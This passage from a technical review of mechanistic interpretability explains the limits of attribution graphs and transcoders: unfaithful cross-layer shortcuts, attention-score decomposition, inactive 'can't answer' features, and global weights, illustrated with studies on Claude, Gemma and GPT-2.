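A graph can also rank effects correctly but get their sizes wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, measures ranking by the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and size by the average difference between them. Suppose a method predicts that three features will fall by 40%, 20% and 10%, and they actually fall by 8%, 4% and 2%. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is five times too large.

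### Making the same change in both models

To test more detailed predictions, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects in later layers. They changed the residual stream at one token position by altering an earlier feature, adding the direction a feature responds to, or adding a random direction. They consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic of the three. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models.

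At each later layer, they subtracted the original activations from the changed ones. This gave one vector of changes for each model. Cosine similarity measures whether the two vectors point the same way, while the normalised error also depends on their lengths:

error = ‖predicted change − actual change‖² / ‖actual change‖²

A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. The two models then diverged more with every layer.

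The two figures fit together. If r is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the actual one, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives

error = 1 + r² − 1.6r.

When the predicted and actual changes have the same length, r = 1 and the error is 0.4, so differences in direction alone could explain the reported error. If the predicted change kept that direction but was three times as long as the actual change, the error would be 5.2, far worse than predicting no change.

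Ameisen and colleagues found that the predicted direction of an effect became gradually less accurate in later layers, while its predicted size could become catastrophically wrong. They suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also increases the number by which the model divides it, which limits the change's effect, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

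Larger CLTs reconstruct MLP outputs better than smaller ones, but they predicted the direction of changes slightly less accurately and made larger errors in their size. PLTs and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. PLTs had smaller errors one layer after the change, but errors in the largest PLT models then grew slightly faster. *DifFRACT* (2026), which uses transcoders to study an image generator, similarly warns that a small error in each block can compound over 16 layers and four generation steps until the image changes substantially.

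### Why group tests can still succeed

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies usually change and measure whole groups of features. The invented figures below show how a prediction can be right for a group but wrong for every feature in it.

| Texas feature | Predicted change | Actual change |
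| --- | --- | --- |
| First | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Second | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Third | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Fourth | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Whole group | −4.0 | −4.0 |

The predictions are off by 0.7 per feature on average, but the errors cancel in the total. Even if they did not, a researcher who checked only whether the group became weaker would count the prediction as correct.

Tests of the output are also easy to pass. In Gemma 2 2B's California swap, "Sacramento" was nearly three times as likely as the second most likely word, so it would still have ranked first if the intervention's effect had been considerably smaller.

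The number of layers after the intervention also matters, because errors can build up in them. The California swap left only four MLP layers that could change in response. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons, the change began at layer 5 of the 18-layer model, which left many more. Researchers also often choose the layer and strength that produce the clearest effect, whereas the comparisons averaged over different layers.

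The case studies' conclusion that a group of Texas features promotes "Austin" can therefore be correct even if many individual edges are inaccurate. There is much less reason to trust the graph's predictions of how one feature affects another ten layers later.

### How an accurate CLT can describe the wrong steps

Better reconstruction would not necessarily make a graph faithful. A CLT feature can write directly to much later layers, so the CLT can reproduce a layer's output while skipping the steps the model used to compute it.

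CLT graphs have shorter paths than PLT graphs. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. Shorter paths are easier to follow, and a single missing feature is less likely to break them. They may also remove repetition that really occurs in the model. In many models, the residual stream grows across layers, so the model has to keep amplifying old information to prevent newer information from drowning it out. A CLT can represent all of that amplification with one early feature.

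But the CLT graph for this prompt also does not show the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features. If the original model contains that loop, suppressing the Denmark features partway through the model should weaken later Copenhagen features. The CLT graph would not predict this, because it places the Copenhagen features in layer 1.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean model whose mechanism the researchers built by hand. Its four inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. It has to decide whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes

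e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false. Then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one pair meets the condition, the sum inside the last bracket is 0, so i is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT that reproduced both layers perfectly but never used a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table. A simplified version of one such feature is

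k = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3).

k is 1 for the inputs above and 0 for the other 15 possible inputs. It can write the correct values of e and g to the first layer's output and of i to the second layer's. Three similar features cover the other combinations for which the answer is true. The resulting graph shows four one-step routes from the inputs to the answer, although the model always takes two steps.

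An intervention between the layers would reveal the mistake. If a researcher sets e to 0, the original model computes i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The CLT graph has no edge from e to i, so it predicts that i will remain 1. An ordinary test that suppresses k would miss the mistake. It removes what k wrote to e and g, so the original model's answer disappears, as the graph predicts.

The lookup table can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original model gives e = 2 and i = 1, but all four lookup features are 0, so the lookup table gives i = 0.

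Training encourages this kind of shortcut because using one early feature often incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than reproducing a chain. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes vectors of equal length to four layers, their combined length is √4 = 2 times that of one vector. Four separate features with the same activation, each writing one such vector, would have a total length of four times that of one vector. The tanh in the penalty can further reduce the amount that extra decoder vectors add.

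PLTs can be unfaithful for a different reason. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. A faithful transcoder can use the fact that

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

with separate features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole example, which let it use one active feature instead of three. A feature like this can be accurate on the repeated example but wrong nearby. If the first input changed from 1 to 0, the feature might switch off and remove all three outputs. The original layer would keep the other two at 1.

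### Does this happen in real language models?

Transcoders may stay fairly close to the original mechanism because they have to match the model after every layer, not just at the end. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The Boolean model shows that the constraint is weaker for a CLT, because a CLT can match the second layer's output without using what the first layer wrote. A PLT trained on the same model did learn the intermediate step.

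A lookup table is also much easier to learn for 16 possible inputs than for ordinary text, so the Boolean model may exaggerate the problem. But the researchers found signs of a similar shift in real models. In GPT-2 Small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while a comparable PLT had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the PLT graphs were spread much more evenly.

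The two kinds of graph can also show different mechanisms for the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B completes part of a standard software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the PLT graph, general features for present-tense verbs combine with features for words about selling. In the CLT graph, the path runs mostly from early features for particular tokens, which suggests memorisation. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention also worked on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the model can use the verb features, which the researchers could not find in the CLT. It does not prove that the rest of the PLT graph is right, because nobody knows the true mechanism.

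Accuracy tests may not show which kind of transcoder is better. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs and PLTs performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs in an image-recognition model. Both stayed close to the original model's performance when they replaced only late layers, and both did worse when they replaced all layers. Two graphs can therefore show different steps even when their transcoders are about equally accurate.

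### Training for faithfulness

One possible remedy is to train a transcoder to respond to small changes in the same way as the MLP. Olah did this by adding a penalty for differences between their Jacobians (matrices of derivatives):

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation, but software can estimate the penalty by comparing the responses that random directions produce. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the feature for the repeated input. Olah presents the result as very preliminary and does not think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. In a real model, one neuron may help represent many concepts, so part of the Jacobian may be unrelated to the concepts active on a prompt.

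Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in real models and found that much of the agreement came from features that closely match single neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, these "neuron features" made up a large share of the active features in late layers, often more than half. The other features matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly and varied more between training runs with different random starts. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as a transcoder did.

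This strengthens the case for building graphs from neurons, but transcoders still have advantages. They reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately and have features for some narrow concepts that individual neurons don't detect. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example was on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Transcoder features, though more readable, may therefore be less reliable for predicting the effects of interventions.

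Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained transcoders to be interchangeable with the layers they imitate. They used two related 7-billion-parameter models, one trained to reason at length, and their transcoders represented only the difference between the two models' MLPs. The models have 28 layers, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible combinations of transcoders and original MLPs. They trained on a small selection of these, switching from one version to the other at each layer and penalising any change in the final output.

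Without this penalty, the error in the internal activations stayed low, but the output became much less accurate when transcoders replaced only some of the layers. This is direct evidence that low reconstruction error does not ensure accurate output. The penalty may be harder to use for ordinary transcoders, because they have to imitate a whole MLP, which is harder than imitating the difference between two related MLPs.

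Hu and colleagues also tested an intervention in both versions of the reasoning model. They used attribution graphs to identify about 5,600 features involved in producing words such as "wait". Removing these features from the transcoders shortened answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the real reasoning model also shortened answers, but slightly reduced accuracy. The transcoders predicted the main effect correctly, though this was again a test of a large group of features.

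In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the weights of a small language model into simple parts instead of using transcoders. About 10,000 of these parts are in use, and about 205 matter at any one position. The output should stay the same when a researcher removes any combination of the other parts. This is stricter than requiring it to stay the same when they are all removed at once, because two parts may cancel each other out, in which case removing only one would change the output.

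There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and searches for those that do the most damage. The results depend on how long the search runs. The table shows the KL divergence between the output probabilities and the original model's, which is 0 when they are identical.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |

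The parts hold up reasonably well under a short search but not under a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, so it is unclear which row should count as success. Their method also reproduced the model's output better than PLTs or CLTs with the same number of active units. That clear advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods for the same goals, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. The target model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, so the method may not work as well on larger models.

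### How many interventions could be planned in advance?

Since the graph's predictions are imperfect, one could try to measure the effects of all possible interventions and store the results with the graph. This is realistic for single features but not for groups. For a prompt with 1,000 active features, the numbers are:

| Features suppressed together | Possible experiments |
| --- | --- |
| One | 1,000 |
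| Two | 499,500 |
| Three | 166,167,000 |
| Any number | About 10³⁰¹ |

These figures assume one layer range and one strength. Trying 16 ranges and five strengths would multiply them by 80, giving 80,000 experiments on single features and almost 40 million on pairs. Activating features that are inactive on the prompt would add many more, since a CLT can have millions of features.

Software can run all the single-feature experiments as one batch, much as Ameisen and colleagues did for their correlations. The batch is technically a second round, because a first run must identify the active features, but a researcher can set the rule "suppress each active feature in turn" before seeing the graph. At one intervention setting, the batch takes about as many model runs as the graph takes backward passes. Researchers could therefore store the measured effects of single-feature interventions instead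 of relying on the graph's predictions.

The single-feature results do not determine the effect of intervening on a group of features. In the Boolean example with e = g = 1, removing either value lowers i by 1, but removing both also lowers i by 1, rather than by the sum of 2. The combined effect can also be larger than the sum. When two features do the same job, removing either may have little effect because the other is sufficient, while removing both changes the answer.

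Researchers therefore have to select groups of features, and the graph saves the most work at this step. The annotated Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B has a Texas group of six features. With 1,000 active features, there are about 1.4 quadrillion possible groups of six, and almost none would be worth testing. If a researcher uses the graph to form five groups, there are only 31 ways to suppress one or more of them. Testing all 31 at 80 settings would take 2,480 runs, which could form a single batch. A program could also form the groups, as Birardi and Paulo's did before trying seven combinations in each swap.

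A batch selected in this way misses whatever the graph misses. In the Boolean model, the CLT has no separate feature for e, so a researcher who relied on its graph would never plan the experiment that reveals the missing step. It would help to add experiments that do not depend on the graph, such as suppressing neurons in layers where the CLT has few active features. These could run in the same batch, so they would need more compute but not another round of experiments.

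## When one graph is not enough

A reader can study an attribution graph carefully and still not find the step that decided the answer. The step may lie in a part of the model that the method leaves out, or the transcoder may have no feature for it. There are three ways to fill such a gap:

- **A richer graph:** software stores more information about the same run, which adds no round.
- **More graphs:** software computes graphs for other prompts or output tokens, which adds no round if somebody chose them in advance.
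- **A new round:** a researcher runs an experiment whose design depends on an earlier result.

| Gap | What the reader sees | Remedy | Can it join the first round? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Where information came from, but not why the model attended there | Richer graph | Yes |
| Inactive features | Nothing | More graphs | Only if somebody already suspects the right contrast |
| Error nodes | A path that stops | Richer graph from a better transcoder, or patching | Yes |
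| Long answers | The reasons for one token | More graphs | Yes, but reading them takes very long |
| Other prompts | One example of a mechanism | More graphs, or weights that hold for all prompts | Often, but a precise test may need a new round |

### Why the model attended where it did

The "Aunt Sally" graph left out how the model used the repeated "Aunt" to find the name. Ameisen and colleagues give a harder example, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from the token "B" and from features active on the tokens after "(B)". This shows that the model copied the letter B, but not why it chose B over A or C.

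Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these "correct answer" features play a crucial role. The researchers guessed that attention copies the letter B onto the tokens of "1945", where the features are active, and that at the end of the prompt, attention finds those features and retrieves the letter. They say much of this is conjecture. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence from activation patching that attention in a few middle layers makes the choice of answer letter.

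### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to add the missing step to the graph. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key is that position's attention score, and the head attends most to the positions with the highest scores.

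Queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream, apart from normalisation. If one writes the stream at each position as a sum of features, the score therefore splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = (1/√d) · Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (W_Q v_i) · (W_K v_j) + terms for biases and errors.

Feature i is active at the query position with activation a_i, and feature j is active at the key position with activation a_j. They contribute the vectors v_i and v_j to the residual stream. The matrix W_Q turns v_i into a query and W_K turns v_j into a key, both of length d. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same double sum and treats the part without activations as a property of the head's weights that is the same on every prompt.

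A reader also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. For an edge from feature s at position p_s to feature t at position p_t, Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading" for each head h:

loading_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t).

The matrices V_h and O_h determine what the head reads from one position and writes to the other. The last factor is how strongly the head attended. The reader picks an edge, finds the heads with the highest loadings, and looks at the largest pairs in their scores.

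All these numbers come from the run that produced the graph, so adding them doesn't require another round. But there can be a lot of them. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself. With GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and 100 active features per position, that would give about 300 million terms. Software can instead store the activations and calculate a score's terms only when a reader asks for them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an interface that does this in real time for any pair of positions.

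Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of terms. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights are zero. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and split the space of queries and keys into a few readable components.

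### What the pairs revealed

For "Aunt Sally", the pairs show two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attend to the preceding "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they copy "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" and letting the rest of the model's computation change in response. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result. They think other heads compensate when some stop attending, because holding the other heads' attention fixed more than halved the number they needed to change. This compensation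 does not appear in stored scores because it happens only after an intervention.

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The "Yes" graph contained a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" graph contained one for statements that don't fit together. Both of these features received much of their input from similar features on the word "banana", so the features alone did not explain the different answers.

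One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set attends to it when the colour doesn't fit. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the first set's attention scores and lowers the second's, while pairing "red" with "banana" does the opposite. Injecting one "red" feature into the queries and suppressing one "yellow" feature switched the heads' attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

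The same heads seem to check the sum 18 + 5 = 23. Here, a feature for numbers five apart matches the 5 in the question. Kamath and colleagues again found no clear sign that the model first calculates 23 and then compares it with the stated answer.

### How far to trust the attention scores

A large term in a score may have no effect on where the model attends, because attention depends on how a position's score compares with the others. Suppose a head's score for each option in the World War II question is the sum of two terms. One is the same for every option, and the other comes from the "correct answer" features. These figures are invented:

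| Option | Term for any option | Term for the correct answer | Score | Share of attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | about 11% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | about 79% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | about 11% |

The 4 is the largest term for option B. But removing it from all three options would leave the shares unchanged, while removing the 2 would make the shares equal. The reader therefore has to compare scores across positions. Kamath and colleagues store the information needed for this but have no automatic way to identify the comparisons that matter.

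Two transcoder features several layers apart can be connected through many chains of attention heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. This also gives up an advantage of transcoders, because the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the edges for those steps may describe only what happens very close to the original prompt.

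For the World War II question, the largest pairs match the "correct answer" features with features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads also tend, more weakly, to attend to correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and injecting them at A or C.

The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that models can't answer all multiple-choice questions by marking the correct option as they process it. When the options come before the question, the model can't mark one as correct because it hasn't read the question yet. Yet the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. The attention heads that contributed most directly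 to the answer were nearly the same in both cases.

This is a good reason not to generalise from the World War II graph, but it doesn't refute the account of that prompt. The post covers only Llama 3 models and acknowledges that both mechanisms might use the same heads. A head could match "correct answer" features when the question comes first and the content of the answer when the question comes last. Calculating the feature pairs for both orders would test this, and one batch could include both orders.

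Luger and colleagues later found that the main head for the World War II question has a broader role. The text that activated it most did not involve multiple choice. The head also helped with classifying sentiment and following a dialogue between two speakers, where it seemed to retrieve the content the model had marked as relevant. They think these are all the same behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples.

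In 2025, the Neuronpedia overview by Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models. The HeadVis release in May 2026 made reproducing it easier. It includes an open-source interface and a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B, but users have to supply the software that calculates attributions for their own model.

### Features that are switched off

Graphs normally include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. In the graph for this answer, features for Jordan promote basketball, and the word "sport" promotes sports in general. The graph doesn't show why Claude answered instead of saying that it didn't know.

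Lindsey and colleagues found the explanation by asking the same question about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names promoted this group, and so did features that are active in any conversation with a user. This suggests that Claude declines to answer by default and answers only if something overrides that default.

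They then returned to the Jordan prompt, where the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker, and traced those features' inputs. Features for known people and known answers were suppressing them. Adding an inactive feature to a graph is simple once somebody has identified it, because its preactivation has inputs just as an active feature's does. But the CLT has about 128,000 inactive features for every active one at a typical token, so adding them all is impractical.

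Steering mostly supported this account:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Batkin | Activate "known answer" features | Claude names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Claude sometimes gives answers such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Claude does not decline to answer |

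The last result was unexpected, and the other interventions needed activations far stronger than those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Even so, it helped explain a mistake Claude made. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, as if recognising the name were enough to override the default. None were active when the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and Claude said it could not confidently name a paper. Strongly suppressing the features on the Karpathy prompt eventually made Claude decline there too.

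As described, this investigation takes five rounds: the Batkin graph, the Jordan graph, a set of interventions, the questions about papers, and more interventions. Two rounds could have been enough. In the first, software could have computed all the graphs together, using a rule to trace any feature active on one prompt of a pair but not the other. All the interventions could then have run in the second.

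To follow that plan, a researcher must already suspect that familiarity matters. A researcher who only wanted to know why Claude said "Basketball" would have little reason to compare a famous name with an invented one, though someone studying hallucination might well do so.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest suppressing active features to see which inactive ones switch on, which requires no such guess. Software could suppress each active feature in turn, covering a whole prompt in one batch of runs. But this search would miss a feature if two others were each strong enough to keep it inactive alone, because suppressing either one would leave the other in place.

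### Paths that stop at error nodes

The graph gives no sign that a "can't answer" feature is missing, but error nodes show where the explanation ends, as in the graph for the malware request with scrambled spelling. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like this, so it reproduced the MLP outputs poorly on the scrambled words.

Adding attention scores does not solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features in the World War II question back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The enriched graph therefore helps explain how Claude selects an option already marked as correct, but not how it worked out which option was correct.

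A better transcoder would produce a richer graph, but it isn't obvious how to train one. The Neuronpedia overview describes fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 so that the whole replacement model would match the original's output more closely. The divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. The overview also recommends a simpler change that seems to help more, which is to train transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the extra ones. This lets the level of sparsity depend on the prompt instead of being fixed for all text during training.

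A researcher could also compute a second graph for the malware request in normal spelling. This can be planned in advance because the unusual spelling is visible in the prompt. The second graph might show how a request for malware leads to a refusal, but it could not show how the model decoded the scrambled words, because the second prompt has none.

Activation patching avoids error nodes because it copies a whole activation, including whatever the transcoder missed. Patching every layer at every token of a 20-token prompt in an 18-layer model would take 360 runs, and software could do them when it computes the graph, without adding a round of follow-up experiments. The results would show where the important information is, but not what it represents.

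### Long answers

A graph usually explains one token, so a researcher studying a longer answer has to choose which token to explain. Sometimes a single token indicates the whole decision. Claude learned in training to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "I" to study its refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia.

Other answers have no such token. Software could compute graphs for all 500 tokens of a long answer in one round, but a person would need one to two hours to read each graph, or 500 to 1,000 hours in total. Labelling all 500 graphs with the cheapest version of Patel and colleagues' program would cost about $25, if its price of 5 cents per graph held for prompts that long. Somebody would still have to work out how the 500 explanations fit together.

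Graphs for different tokens need to be fitted together because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the last line of a calculation repeats a number from 200 tokens earlier, the graph for the repeated number may lead back to the earlier one and stop, just as the "Aunt Sally" graph stops at "Sally". To find out where the number came from, the reader needs the graph for the earlier token.

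*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes a similar problem with other attribution tools, which become very slow on long reasoning and tend to attribute the output to the model's own intermediate text instead of the original prompt. The paper presents FlashTrace, a faster method meant to correct both faults. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues divide a model's written reasoning into units and estimate how much each unit affects the probability of later ones. The number of runs this requires grows only in proportion to the number of units.

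Wei and colleagues' method doesn't use the model's internals, so it can't replace a graph, but it could help a researcher choose which tokens to build graphs for. If the researcher reads the results before choosing, the graphs are part of a new round of experiments. Software could instead select the ten most influential units automatically, so that no person has to make a decision between the two steps.

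### From one prompt to a general rule

The Neuronpedia overview describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", meaning records of what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Luger and colleagues describe an attention head with a limit that the attributions for individual examples did not suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku receives a year such as 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. The attributions for individual years pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

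Testing every year takes 1,000 runs, which can all be planned in advance. Other tests depend on ideas that come only from earlier results. Luger and colleagues noticed that another head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. After trying some sentences of their own, they began to suspect that the head detects things that don't belong together. They then wrote 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The sentences could run as one batch, but nobody would have written them without the earlier results. Much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text still didn't fit the pattern.

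Researchers can look for general mechanisms by computing many graphs and finding what they share. Lindsey and colleagues did this for 200 harmful requests, averaging each feature's influence across the graphs. They found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Claude refused. This method can miss a shared mechanism if the transcoder has split a concept into several features, as it had for "during", because each prompt may activate a different one.

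### Weights that hold for every prompt

Global weights describe how features are connected regardless of the prompt. The simplest are virtual weights, but many of these reflect interference between features that are never active together.

Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by combining each virtual weight V_ij, from source i to target j, with data on how often the two features are active together:

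adjusted weight = V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j].

E stands for an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on text where the target is strongly active. If two features are never active together, the fraction is 0, so even a very large virtual weight becomes 0. If the source has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 1.

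With this adjustment, many more of the strongest connections of the feature for naming games made sense. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also became strong, so the adjustment does more than remove interference. It covers only connections within one token position, not those that run through attention.

Restricting the features to a narrow subject works better. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, they could interpret most connections. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. These connections give a more general picture of addition than the graph for 36 + 59 does.

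The adjusted weights also helped Lindsey and colleagues study refusals. Starting from a feature for harmful requests in general, the researchers found that its inputs included features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer systems. The features that were influential in the 200 graphs were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights. Computing these weights doesn't add a round of experiments, because it requires only the transcoder and a body of text. Interventions are still needed to test whether the original model uses the connections.

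The adjustment also removes some connections that matter. When a "known answer" feature completely suppresses a "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0, as it is for interference. Global weights could therefore omit the connection that explains why Claude answers the question about Michael Jordan, and researchers would still need a comparison like the one with Michael Batkin to find it.
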